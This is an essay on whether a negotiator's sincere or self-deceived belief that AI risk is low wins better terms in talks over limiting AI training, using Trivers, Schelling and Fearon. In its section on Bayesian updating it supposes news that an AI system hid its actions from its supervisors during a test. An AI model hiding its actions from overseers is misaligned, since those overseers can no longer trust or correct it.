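# Self-deception as a bargaining advantage in negotiations over AI risk

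## What the claim is and how a bargain over AI limits works

Self-deception means coming to believe something because the belief is useful or welcome, by seeking, interpreting or recalling evidence in a biased way. The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel argued that it helps people persuade others. The economist Thomas Schelling made a related argument, that a negotiator who cannot give way gets more. Together, these arguments lead to the claim that, in talks on limiting advanced AI, a negotiator who sincerely believes the risk is low may get better terms than one who does not, because the belief is convincing and hard to bargain away.

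### A bargain between two states

Suppose that two states with large AI industries discuss a joint limit on training the most powerful systems. Such talks are plausible, since Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in September 2026 that their countries could continue an AI dialogue, according to the Chinese readout described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*. Under the limit, the two states would lose 100 units of value between them in idle data centres and forgone products, and they are negotiating how to divide that loss. Without a limit, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each state would lose 1,000 units. One delegation puts that chance at 8%, and the other sincerely puts it at 3%. These figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that the limit removes the danger entirely and that each state counts only its own losses.

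The delegation with the higher risk estimate is the worried side, since it values an agreement more. The other is a sincere sceptic, a negotiator who really believes the risk is low, for whatever reason. If the talks fail, both states keep building. The rest of the bargain depends on how each side values this no-agreement outcome. The worried side expects to lose 8% of 1,000, or 80 units, without a deal, so it would accept any share of the cost up to 80 rather than walk away. The sceptic expects to lose 30 and will accept up to 30.

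These two figures are the parties' reservation points. A reservation point is the worst deal a party would still take. Rowe's MIT teaching note *More Terms in Negotiation* defines it as the point at which a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement becomes preferable to negotiating. The bargaining range is the set of terms that both parties prefer to no agreement, which the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School also calls the zone of possible agreement. Here the sceptic will carry at most 30, so the worried side must carry at least 70, and it will carry at most 80, which gives a range of 70 to 80. In general, the worried side's share must lie between *C* − *sL* and *wL*, where *L* is the loss, *C* is the cost of the limit, and *w* and *s* are the worried and sceptical estimates.

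A party makes a concession when it moves to an offer that is worse for itself than its last one. For example, the worried side might first offer to bear half the cost and later offer to bear 72 percent. Concessions stay within the limits set by the reservation points and do not by themselves change those limits. Rowe notes that the distance between the reservation points can be negative, in which case no settlement is possible unless at least one side's reservation point changes.

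Had both delegations put the chance at 8%, the worried side's share could have been anywhere from 20 to 80 units, and an even split would have been available. The sceptic's low estimate looks like an advantage because it removes every settlement in which the worried side carries less than 70. But it also narrows the range to between 70 and 80, which leaves less room for agreement. At an estimate of 1%, the sceptic would carry no more than 10, the worried side would still carry no more than 80, and nobody would cover the remaining 10. If the chance really was 8%, the result would be an impasse, meaning that the two states failed to agree although terms existed that would have left both better off. Impasse can also happen when the parties do see a range, if each holds out for too much of it.

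The reasoning comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon imagines two players dividing $100, each of whom can instead fight, at a cost of $20, for an even chance of the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. If each player feels certain of winning, fighting seems worth $80 to both, and no split would satisfy them, even though only their beliefs have changed. A low estimate of AI risk has the same effect as confidence in victory because it makes having no agreement look better. The analogy is imperfect because two players can't both win a war. If both are confident of victory, at least one must be wrong, and the war will reveal it, whereas two AI powers could both be right to feel safe, or both be wrong.

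### Lying, disagreement, self-deception and avoidance

A delegate who tells the other side that the risk is low may simply be lying. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard definition of lying as saying something one believes false with the intent to deceive. A delegate who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 8% but tells the other side it is 3% is a feigned sceptic.

In an honest disagreement, by contrast, both parties believe what they say and have reached their views by weighing the evidence as best they can. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) give an example in *Why They Disagree*, where they used language models to help break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into chains of premises. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argued that the catastrophic risks are overstated because capability will arrive gradually and countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs.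 Roman Yampolskiy, also a computer scientist, argued that permanent control of a superintelligent system is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine, and that an existential failure allows no second attempt. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they differ in their forecasts and in their views of cause and effect. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why either man argues as he does, so calling the disagreement honest is a charitable reading, though nothing in the arguments counts against it.

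Cowen and Hanson's suggestion that typical disagreements are dishonest seems too strong for AI risk. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, they base it on results showing that honest truth-seekers who start from the same prior beliefs should not knowingly disagree, since each would treat the other's opinion as evidence and adjust. Fearon accepts this result for fully rational agents with the same information, but finds it entirely plausible that military analysts reach different conclusions simply because the problem is too complex for them. Forecasting the behaviour of machines that do not yet exist is hardly easier, so people may honestly disagree about that too.

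A self-deceived speaker is again sincere, but a motive has shaped the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives a minimal description in which a person seems to acquire and keep a false belief despite contrary evidence, because of some motivation or emotion, and may behave in ways that suggest some awareness of the truth. Philosophers dispute almost everything beyond this, including whether the self-deceiver must intend the result. In Alfred Mele's account, no intention is necessary. Roughly, it is enough that a wish biases how the person treats the evidence and that this bias produces the false belief. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, gives the case of a woman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. The loan suggests that she believes what she says, because someone who was only pretending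 would have had little reason to borrow.

A comparable case in AI would be an official whose career depends on a national AI programme. When a model passes a safety test, the official concludes that the model is safe. When it fails, the official concludes that the tests are working well and that the engineers will fix the fault. No test result could raise the official's estimate of the danger, yet the official feels fair-minded. Most philosophers require a self-deceived belief to be false, but nobody can yet say whether a low estimate of AI risk is false. Self-deception here therefore depends on how the belief is formed, and such a belief could turn out to be true. The wider term "motivated belief" covers any belief shaped by what its holder gains from it as well as by evidence. It applies to worried people too, since a researcher whose funding depends on alarm has a motive to believe the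 risk is high.

Deliberately avoiding information changes what evidence people have, but not how they interpret it. For example, a ministry might decline to test whether its best model could help build a biological weapon, so that its delegates can truthfully say they know of no such danger. The delegates are not lying, and they may interpret the evidence they do have flawlessly. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, point out that selective seeking can bias beliefs even if people process the information they encounter without bias. The boundary with self-deception is blurred, since a biased search is one of the ways people deceive themselves. But the avoider knows that a question has gone unasked, whereas the self-deceiver believes the search was fair.

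### Why an observer struggles to tell disagreement from self-deception

A leaked document or a witness can expose a lie, but a self-deceived sceptic, like an honest one, has no hidden opinion to expose. The two may also respond to news in the same way. Bayes' rule, the standard account of rational learning, shows why. Under the rule, a person multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose that both sceptics put the probability of a dangerous world at 3% and then read that an AI system hid its actions from its supervisors during a test. If they judge this to be 1.2 times as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one, they move to about 3.6%. With a ratio of 4, they would move to about 11%. An outsider who sees the move from 3% to 3.6% cannot tell whether the ratio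 of 1.2 reflects a considered view of such tests or a wish that they meant little. Little and Nunnari make the general point that even someone who knows a person's earlier and later beliefs cannot call the change irrational without knowing the true likelihoods.

Climate change offers a close parallel. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, describe two people who dismiss a scientific report and accept an article calling global warming a hoax. One wants to protect an existing opinion, while the other wants the truth but distrusts scientists and trusts the news outlet. Both end up with the same belief, but changing their minds would take quite different approaches.

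The problem is worse when the evidence fits several explanations. The experiments in *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) start from the observation that competing models can explain the same information but imply different things about what nobody has observed. A strict Bayesian weighs all the models and averages their predictions, but some people pick one model and may switch to another, so a motive can influence their choice. Disputes about AI risk are largely of this kind. When Koçak and colleagues compared opposing arguments about existential risk, causal claims and forecasts made up about two-thirds of the underlying points of conflict. Current facts made up 19%, half of what would be expected from their share of the premises.

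One remedy is to examine a person's reasoning instead of their conclusion. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), which concerns AI systems working as analysts, recommends examining the intermediate steps, because a fair analyst with a strong prior can reach the same conclusion as one who looks for evidence to support it. This may be feasible within one's own government, but a foreign delegation is unlikely to hand over its working papers.

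### Two things a sincere belief might do

Fearon shows that if a state loses nothing by making a statement and could win gentler treatment with it, the state will make it whether or not it is true, so the listener learns nothing from it. "We think the danger is small" is such a statement. Sincerely believing it can therefore be an advantage only if the belief shows in ways that someone pretending to be sceptical could not easily copy, such as manner, consistency or actions that require sacrifice. If it does show, the belief could help its holder in two separate ways.

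The persuasion effect is the advantage a sceptic gains when their sincere belief changes the other side's estimate of the risk. It works only if the other side treats the sceptic's opinion as evidence about AI. That is reasonable if the sceptic may know something, for instance about unpublished safety methods, but unreasonable if the opinion merely follows the sceptic's interests.

The commitment effect is the advantage a belief brings by convincing the other side that the believer will refuse worse terms. The worried side can still think the danger is 8% and the sceptic a fool, as long as it accepts that the sceptic will act on the 3%, that argument or evidence is unlikely to change that figure during the talks, and that the sceptic's view decides what the state does. An envoy's scepticism does not commit the state if the president at home is worried. Since negotiators seldom know the other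 side's limit exactly, the worried side also faces the trade-off that Powell (2006) describes for states bargaining under the threat of war, in which a larger offer concedes more but is more likely to be accepted. A counterpart who plainly believes the low figure pushes the worried side towards the larger offer.

The two effects can work against each other. Suppose the sceptic is so persuasive that the worried side's estimate falls from 8% to 6%. The worried side will now carry at most 60 units of the cost, but the sceptic still insists that it carry 70, so they reach no agreement. Whether persuasion has got the sceptic "better terms" depends on what the sceptic wants. It has done harm if the sceptic wanted an agreement that left it little of the cost to carry, but it has worked as intended if the sceptic wanted a looser limit or none.

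Once the worried side concludes that the sceptic is self-deceived, it has little reason to adopt the sceptic's estimate, so the persuasion effect should fade. The commitment effect could survive, since a stubborn belief binds the sceptic just as well if it is false. But if self-deceivers retain some awareness of the facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows, the sceptic may abandon the belief under pressure, and the worried side would have reason to wait if it suspected this.

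### Why AI risk leaves room for motive

Motives can sway people's beliefs only when the evidence leaves room for disagreement, as it does on AI risk. Koçak and colleagues extracted 209 conclusions about existential risk from podcasts, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, and the counts measure attitudes rather than probabilities, but they show that a negotiator can find articulate people on either side.

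Feedback about the worst risks is also slow. The woman with the failing business will see her accounts within months, but a government that underestimates the chance of losing control of an AI system might see nothing wrong for years, and the evidence that settles the question could be the catastrophe itself. Smaller incidents will come sooner, though people can disagree about what they imply for the worst case, as the example of the hidden actions showed.

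A minister's stake in continuing AI development may also bias what they believe about its risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mele explains why motives bias some beliefs and not others by proposing that people test ideas in ways that help them avoid the mistakes they would find most harmful. For a minister, wrongly believing that AI is dangerous would soon mean lost revenue, lost military advantage and angry companies. Wrongly believing that it is safe could do far more harm, but the harm would come later and be shared with everyone else. Whether the minister would therefore worry less about the second mistake is a question of psychology, and the size of the possible catastrophe could have the opposite effect. The developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) were less motivated to address risks that competed with product goals or raised costs. That finding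 concerns their willingness to act, and people can neglect a risk they have estimated accurately.

### Evidence that bears on the claim

Evolutionary theory can explain why people might have a capacity for self-deception, but a trait that helped people in small groups of acquaintances may not help states. Schelling's work on commitment addresses the other route to a bargaining advantage and can show when it helps to be unable to concede. Formal models make the assumptions explicit. They can show when a low estimate of the risk wins better terms and when it destroys the deal, but not how often either happens in practice.

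Experiments can test the psychological steps one at a time. Persuasion experiments can show whether people argue more convincingly for claims they believe, and bargaining experiments can show whether people with biased beliefs get better deals or just fail to agree more often. Participants usually play for modest sums, so past treaty talks and the record of leaders who tried to seem irrational are a useful check under real stakes, though historians can rarely isolate the effect of one belief. AI diplomacy is the closest match in subject, but public positions reveal little about private estimates of the danger. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned in Shenzhen in November 2026 that regulation could hamper innovation. Someone could point out that drawback whatever their estimate of the danger.

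## The evolutionary argument that self-deception helps people persuade others

The theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others began as one sentence in Trivers's 1976 foreword to *The Selfish Gene*, Richard Dawkins's book on evolution. Trivers suggested that if animals commonly deceive one another, natural selection should favour those that can spot deception, and then also a degree of self-deception, since an animal that is unaware of its own motives cannot give them away. In *Representations and decision rules in the theory of self-deception*, the psychologist Pinker (2011) called this perhaps the most profound sentence for its length in all of social science.

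### From one sentence to a theory

False beliefs usually do harm, so it is puzzling that evolution would favour a tendency to form them. In *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception* (2000), Trivers saw almost no benefit in self-deception for a solitary animal. The benefits arise when others are watching. Trivers proposed that a person stores both a true and a false version of the same fact, the true one in the unconscious mind and the false one in the conscious mind. Observers mostly see what the conscious mind produces, so they encounter the false version first.

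*The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011, *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) set out the full theory. For example, a delegate might say the risk is 3% but privately believe it is 8%. Lying is stressful, and the stress may show in the delegate's eyes, voice or sweating palms. It also takes mental effort, because the delegate must remember the real figure while making every answer fit the false one. The counterpart looks for these signs because they stand to lose by being fooled. A delegate who really believes the risk is 3% has no lie to hide and only has to remember one figure.

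Belief also helps if the claim turns out to be wrong, because people tend to punish a liar more harshly than someone who made an honest mistake. Trivers used himself as an example. For at least 40 years he had pocketed other people's pens, matches and chalk without noticing, and he once walked off with a Jamaican school principal's keys. If anyone challenged him, he could be genuinely surprised and confidently say he hadn't meant to take anything. The habit also had drawbacks, since he pocketed the chalk he needed for his own lectures.

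Von Hippel and Trivers added a more general benefit. People who overrate themselves show more confidence than the facts warrant, and that confidence brings them social advantages even when they have no particular lie to conceal.

### How people come to believe what suits them

Someone who knows a claim is false cannot simply decide to believe it. Von Hippel and Trivers therefore explained self-deception through biases in how people gather, interpret and remember information. They drew on research into how reluctant people are to get medical test results, how existing opinions affect their interpretation of new evidence, and how accurately they recall their own cholesterol readings.

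People can be biased in how they interpret, search for and remember evidence. An official might interpret every safety-test result as reassuring. The official might also stop reading safety reports once one is reassuring, which biases the search even if each report is sound. A year later, the official might remember that the engineers fixed a fault but forget that they never found its cause.

It is less clear whether the official's mind still holds an accurate estimate. Pinker argues that it must, if the word "self-deception" is to mean anything. A thermostat that reads too high is inaccurate without deceiving itself. He thinks self-deception requires the mind to represent the same fact twice, once accurately and once falsely, and the part with the accurate version to control what the other part learns. Mele (1997) rejects this model in *Real self-deception*. He argues that self-deception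 becomes needlessly puzzling when people assume that it works like a person who knows the truth lying to someone else.

The best evidence Trivers cites that self-deceived people hold both a true and a false belief is an experiment by Gur and Sackeim, who played recordings of voices and asked people to pick out their own. Some people denied hearing their own voice when it was playing, yet their skin conductance jumped as it normally does when people hear themselves. Denials became more common after the experimenters made people feel bad about themselves, which suggests that the denials were motivated. But recognising a voice is a simple task with a definite answer, whereas a risk estimate depends on many uncertain judgements. An official who has read only one side may have no accurate estimate to suppress. In that case, pressure during talks would not bring one out, and only new evidence could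 change the official's mind.

### Whether listeners can detect lies in the first place

A serious weakness of the theory is that people are bad at detecting lies. If listeners seldom notice them, liars gain little from believing their own claims. The psychologist Vrij (2011) objected in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* that von Hippel and Trivers gave no evidence that people are good lie detectors and that existing research contradicted them.

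The standard figures on how well people detect lies come from Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which pooled 206 documents and more than 24,000 judges. People without training or equipment were right about 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but 47% of lies.

Newer work with video found a similar result. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia (2025) asked 100 students to record two half-minute clips each. In one, the student described a real story from the *New York Times*. In the other, the student saw a blank screen and was asked to make up a story. In both cases, the student earned $10 if a viewer believed the clip. The 193 viewers watched 20 clips each, knew that half of all the clips were false, and could earn $5 for a correct guess. They believed 56% of the true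 clips and 52% of the false ones.

These figures give a rough limit on what self-deception could add. If a self-deceived speaker came across exactly like a truthful one, self-deception would have raised the chance of being believed by 4 percentage points in Gneezy and Serra-Garcia's experiment and by 8 in Bond and DePaulo's data, where judges accepted 61% of truths and 53% of lies. Self-deception can't explain the low detection rates by having already hidden the signs of lying, because the speakers in the video experiment knew which of their stories was invented. According to the theory, they should have given themselves away.

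Von Hippel and Trivers replied that such studies underestimate how well people detect lies in ordinary life. Laboratory judges usually watch strangers, have little at stake and cannot ask questions. A listener who knows the speaker well and would suffer from being fooled has more information and more reason to look for lies. Vrij found these reasons unconvincing. The video experiment doesn't settle the matter, because its viewers also didn't know the speakers, had a few dollars at stake and couldn't ask questions. The reply gives a plausible reason why the evidence might mislead, but the theory needs evidence that motivated acquaintances catch liars much more often than laboratory judges do.

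People who deceive themselves don't have to keep track of both the truth and a lie, and they have a better defence if their claim proves false. Evolution could favour self-deception even if the advantage were small, as long as it recurred over thousands of conversations in a lifetime and outweighed the harm done by the false belief. A small advantage would matter much less to a government hoping to win one negotiation.

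People seem to overrate how convincing the truth is. The students in the video experiment expected viewers to believe 67% of their true clips, 11 percentage points more than viewers actually believed, while their average guess for the false clips was about right. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let students choose which kind of clip to record and offered them $20 for a false clip that a viewer believed, against $10 for a true one. At the rates seen earlier, a false clip would have earned $10.40 on average and a true one $5.60, yet 67% of students chose to record a true clip. When students received the same sums whether or not anyone believed them, only 18% chose a true clip. Dislike of lying and of risk probably also played a part, but the contrast suggests many people chose the truth because they thought it would persuade. A government might likewise overestimate what it gains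 from sending an envoy who believes the official line.

Vrij also made a simpler point, that people who believe their own stories are not lying. This is fair as a definition, but it doesn't affect the bargaining claim, because the worried side faces the same 3% figure from a sincere sceptic whether or not anyone calls it deception.

### Whether self-deception needs an audience

Egan (2011), in *Self-deception is adaptive in itself*, proposed that self-deception might have evolved because it benefits the individual directly, and that any help in deceiving others is a side benefit. Trivers had allowed for a similar idea in 2000, when he suggested that seeing past setbacks as blessings in disguise may help people look ahead. If Egan is right, an official's low estimate of AI risk could comfort or motivate the official, and we would have no particular reason to expect it to persuade a foreign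 delegation.

Pinker thinks that explanations of this kind fail. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying, but a person only tries things that seem more than 50% likely to work. Evolution could solve the problem by deluding the person into seeing a 70% chance, but lowering the threshold to 30% would be better because other decisions may depend on the same estimate. Pinker compares the inflated estimate to a thermometer set to read five degrees too high. Someone who always dresses too warmly could use it to choose the right clothes, but would leave potted plants outside to die on a 30°F night because the thermometer reads 35°F.

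A government that cultivated a low estimate of AI risk to bargain harder would face the same problem. The estimate would also affect how much it spent on safety testing, how closely it supervised its own companies and whether it prepared for accidents. The government could bargain just as hard by telling its delegates to refuse any deal that left it with more than 30 units of the cost. The false belief is better than the instruction only if the other side can tell what the delegates believe and would call their bluff if they didn't hold the false belief. Pinker accepts the theory in cases like this, where there is an audience to deceive.

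### Statements that do not reflect a settled belief

McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, questioned whether self-deceivers always end up convinced. They noted that little empirical work had tested von Hippel and Trivers's claim, which they called almost entirely speculative, though no less interesting for that. They also asked why everyone isn't a psychopath if smooth deception is so valuable. They answered that people want to think of themselves as moral. Someone who believes a convenient falsehood can mislead others without feeling guilty, and being more persuasive may be a side effect.

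In their account, people try to convince themselves through what they say and do, a process they call self-signalling. One part of the mind produces statements and another judges them, and the two can communicate only through behaviour. If the judging part takes a statement at face value, the person is sincerely deceived. But it may instead discount the statement as self-serving. Even then, the person may feel unable to stop making it, because admitting the opposite would have no obvious ulterior motive and so would be believed. The statement can then become a ritual affirmation that convinces nobody, including the speaker.

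An AI ministry could develop a similar ritual. If its officials treated anyone who voiced doubts as disloyal, they might all keep repeating that the risk is under control, whatever they felt. A delegate from such a ministry would not be a sincere sceptic, but would not quite be lying either. The worried side would learn little from how often or how forcefully the delegate repeated the line, and might grow suspicious of too much insistence. As McKay and colleagues point out, people can also convince themselves and still sound insincere to others.

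The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier (2011) doubted that the biases von Hippel and Trivers had collected were self-deception. In *Self-deception: Adaptation or by-product?*, he attributed them to a tendency to think well of oneself, a tendency to look for reasons that support what one already thinks, and a lack of access to one's unconscious mind. He also argued that biased beliefs can make people worse at getting a message across. This seems right for any audience that can check what it is told. An official who has never taken the case for AI risk seriously will probably answer a well-informed critic badly, while someone who knows that case thoroughly and only feigns scepticism could prepare good replies.

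Even if Mercier is right about the origin of these biases, they could still help in a negotiation, because a by-product can be useful. Later experiments on whether belief makes people more persuasive test this more directly.

### What carries over to diplomacy

The evolutionary argument concerns individuals talking face to face, while diplomats usually work from prepared positions. A delegate who feigns scepticism has little to improvise if colleagues have drafted the statement and rehearsed the likely questions. Interpreters and written texts also hide much of what a listener might notice in a voice or face. Sincerity should therefore help less in formal sessions than in the unscripted dinner conversations where delegates also negotiate.

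The theory fits repeated talks better. Officials who meet for years learn one another's habits and have a great deal at stake, conditions that von Hippel and Trivers say laboratory studies leave out. They also have more opportunity to punish a lie. If a serious AI incident followed years of assurances, a delegate who had really believed them might keep the other side's trust, while a liar would lose it. Sincerity would not protect a delegate whose forecasts kept failing, because the other side could stop relying on those forecasts while still thinking the delegate honest.

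A pretence is harder for a team to keep up than for one person, because any member may slip. Real belief is therefore more valuable to a delegation than to a lone envoy. A government can get it without deceiving anyone, by choosing officials who already think the risk is low. This is a form of strategic delegation, which means sending a negotiator whose views differ from those of the people represented in order to get better terms. However, the worried side may realise why the officials were chosen, and an envoy's sincere opinion is weak evidence about AI if the government picked the envoy for holding it.

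Foreign intelligence services could expose self-deception by a state's delegates. In Trivers's account, the mind hides the truth where an observer will look last, but a state keeps its accurate information in test results, internal memos and budgets, which those services try to read. If only the delegates hold the low estimate of the risk, these records could reveal that their government knows otherwise. If the whole government holds it, the records won't contradict the delegates, but the government will then base its own safety decisions on that estimate, which is the problem Pinker illustrates with a broken thermometer.

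It is also unclear that the state would benefit. Natural selection mostly favours traits that help individuals and their relatives, and Trivers warned against the idea that it favours whatever is good for the group. An official's optimism about AI might win promotions at home while weakening the country's position abroad. Trivers thought self-deception could help cause disasters for whole societies, and gave the American war in Vietnam as an example.

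Most of this argument concerns the persuasion effect, but Trivers also speculated about animals sizing each other up before a fight. Each should pay close attention to how strong and how motivated the other seems to feel, and selective forgetting could make an animal feel stronger and more motivated. This is closer to the commitment effect, because an animal may back down from a rival it thinks it could beat if the rival seems certain to fight.

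## Schelling's argument that a constrained negotiator gets more

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained how losing the freedom to concede can be an advantage. If both parties know the bargaining range, each knows that the other would settle for less than it is asking, so the range alone doesn't determine where they will settle. In Schelling's account, one party eventually concedes because it expects that the other won't. A party therefore gains if it can make itself unable to concede and let the other side see this.

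In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled having the idea in graduate school and then seeing it confirmed during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with work on the Marshall Plan. This is a practitioner's impression rather than a test, and he concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether a negotiator is using the tactic deliberately, by instinct or by accident.

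### How a buyer gains by giving up the power to pay more

Suppose that a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000, and the seller knows both figures. Schelling's solution is for the buyer to make a bet with a third party, forfeiting $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would then cost the buyer $22,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. At $16,000, the buyer gains $4,000, because the house is still worth $20,000 to them. The buyer could also lower the house's value to $16,000 by moving away the business that makes its location convenient, but they would then pay less only by getting less.

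If the chance of an AI catastrophe is really 8%, a sceptic's sincere estimate of 3% works like the bet, because it reduces what the sceptic will concede for a limit but not what the limit is worth to the sceptic's country. If the chance is really 3%, the country has valued the limit correctly.

A belief is a weaker device than the bet. The sceptic who puts the chance at 3% will still carry up to 30 of the 100 units of the limit's cost, and the worried side can bargain for all 30. A state that privately put the chance at 8% but had firmly bound itself to carry no more than 21 would leave the worried side a choice between carrying 79 and no deal. The worried side will carry up to 80, so it should accept 79. A firm pledge can win better terms than a sincere belief, but such pledges may often be unavailable because, as Schelling noted, neither people nor nations have any simple, universal way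 to bind themselves.

### Instructions, pledges, silence and obstinacy

A buyer who acts for someone else can commit to a maximum price without making a bet. Suppose that a company's directors authorise an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Once the seller knows this, there is no point in arguing with the agent. Similarly, American negotiators gain a firm position if the law fixes their terms and Congress plainly won't reconvene in time to change it. Negotiators who are free to get the best deal they can may end up conceding, because the other side expects them to prefer a concession to a breakdown in talks.

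A public pledge binds a negotiator through reputation instead of law. Schelling described union leaders who persuade their members that the employer can afford $2 an hour, and that any negotiator who brings back much less is incompetent. The leaders then can't accept $1.60 even if they want to. Diplomats similarly arrange for critics at home to call every small concession appeasement. This works only if the public learns both the opening demand and the result, so the other side may try to keep the talks secret. It also works better with a principle than with a number, since few people would believe that a union couldn't accept less than $2.07½. A minister could more easily commit to "no limits without proof of harm" than to paying no more than 21% of the cost.

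Cutting off communication can also strengthen a negotiator's position. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagined a couple arguing by telephone about where to meet for dinner. The wife wins by announcing where she is going and hanging up. Her husband can no longer argue with her, so he must either join her or eat alone.

The obstinate man is the case most like the sincere sceptic. Schelling wrote that someone who knocks at a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A clever negotiator may struggle to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. Leaders have nevertheless tried to look irrational enough to carry out ruinous threats, a tactic that became known as the madman strategy.

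Schelling came close to the claim about AI risk when he discussed threats that would hurt both sides. He suggested that someone making such a threat might pretend to believe, wrongly, that their own losses would be small. A delegation that threatens to leave AI talks and keep building could use the same pretence, though one that sincerely doubted the risk would not need to pretend. He also thought that people facing a threat might do best with "genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief", since a sincere reaction may convince the threatener not to bother. If the threatener carries out the threat anyway, both sides lose.

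### Whether a belief meets the conditions

Schelling's devices work only if the constraint is hard to undo, visible to the other side, and in place before the other side commits itself. A belief meets some of these conditions better than others.

A sincere belief is hard to undo at will. An official who sincerely puts the risk at 3% can't decide to believe 8%, even if that would help close a deal. Nor can the worried side pay anyone to cancel the belief. In Schelling's example, by contrast, a buyer bets a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price, and the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him.

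News can change a belief, though. If a serious accident raised an honest sceptic's estimate from 3% to 11%, they would be willing to bear the whole cost of the limit, since their expected loss without it would be 110 units. A delegate bound by law would still have to refuse, and a self-deceived sceptic who played the accident down would barely change their estimate. Self-deception is therefore more useful as a commitment than honest disagreement, because it resists evidence. The advantage is hard to exploit, because the worried side can't easily tell which kind of sceptic it faces and may delay the talks in the hope that news will change the sceptic's mind.

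A negotiator constrained by a belief can also still make trades. The sceptic will not carry more than 30 units for the sake of safety, but might carry 60 in return for a concession on tariffs. Directors can prevent such a trade by forbidding their agent to exceed a set figure.

A bigger difficulty is that a constraint helps a negotiator only if the other side recognises it. Schelling called an undisclosed commitment a needless surrender of flexibility, and a sincere belief that the other side mistakes for posturing is no more useful. The side worried about AI risk can examine speeches and budgets, but someone feigning scepticism can give many of the same speeches and, at some cost, adopt the same budgets.

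A long-held belief has the advantage of being in place before the other side commits itself. A delegate who has argued for ten years that the danger is small took that position before the worried side drafted its demands. An official who talks himself into optimism halfway through the negotiations may be too late. If the worried side's parliament has already forbidden it to carry more than 60 units, the official's new limit of 30 leaves 10 units that nobody will carry. As Schelling put it, it does no good to be incredulous when a messenger delivers a threat to which the sender is already committed.

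### Parfit's drug and Frank's blush

Someone who lacks a useful constraint might try to create one in their own mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) gave an example in *Reasons and Persons* called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". A robber orders a man to open his safe, which holds gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. The man reasonably fears that the robber will kill them all even if he gets the gold, since they could describe his car to the police. He therefore drinks a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He reels about the room, inviting the robber to carry out the threat. Because threats no longer work on him, the robber can only flee.

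Parfit used the case to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The drug is almost ideal as a commitment because it acts within seconds and wears off by itself. Parfit's later version, in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), adds that the robber sees the man drink the drug and knows what it does.

Beliefs are much harder to acquire for a purpose. Parfit imagined a fatally ill man who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, because the man couldn't keep the belief if he remembered where it came from. A government trying to make itself sceptical to get better terms would face the same obstacle. Its officials would have to forget why they had adopted the view, and they would then have no plan for dropping it once the talks were over.

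Even if the worried side found out how the officials came by their view, it might still accept that they would act on that view, just as the robber does not doubt the drug's effect.

Parfit also denied that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it must be rational to act on it. He was answering the philosopher David Gauthier, who held roughly that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, and Parfit thought it absurd to call this rational. A low estimate of AI risk could likewise win a negotiator good terms and still, like Pinker's faulty thermometer, mislead them in other situations.

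The economist Robert Frank proposed that people already have something like the drug in their emotions. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he modeled people's tastes as arising because they help solve problems of trust, by binding people to actions that will later look unattractive. In his example, a blush may expose a lie and embarrass the liar, but a person known to blush has an advantage wherever others need someone they can trust. Frank later extended the idea to other emotions, including rage, and argued that natural selection had shaped them for this purpose.

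*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, a review by Reed and DeScioli (2017), describes an experiment on anger in bargaining. Pairs of people bargained online over one dollar. One player proposed a split, and the other could accept it or leave both with nothing. Before making an offer, the proposer saw a written demand and a short video of the other player's face. When the demand was for 70% of the money, proposers offered more on average if the face was angry than if it was neutral. When the demand was for 50%, anger made no difference, presumably because proposers already believed the other player would turn down less than half.

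The result supports the idea that a display of emotion can make a doubtful refusal credible. But the angry player was an actress trained by the experimenters, and her messages were written in advance. Proposers conceded to someone with no stake in the outcome, which suggests that a good performance may work as well as real conviction, at least between strangers bargaining over very small sums.

The review article *Emotions as strategic signals* questions the game theory behind Frank's account. It interprets him as relying on a version of Gauthier's view that rational people will keep agreements even when they would gain by breaking them, and considers the criticism of that view devastating. The bargaining claim depends less on this theory than Frank's account does, because it requires the worried side to expect a refusal, and a sceptic who thinks the limit is a bad deal has an ordinary reason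 to refuse.

### Appointing a sceptic instead of becoming one

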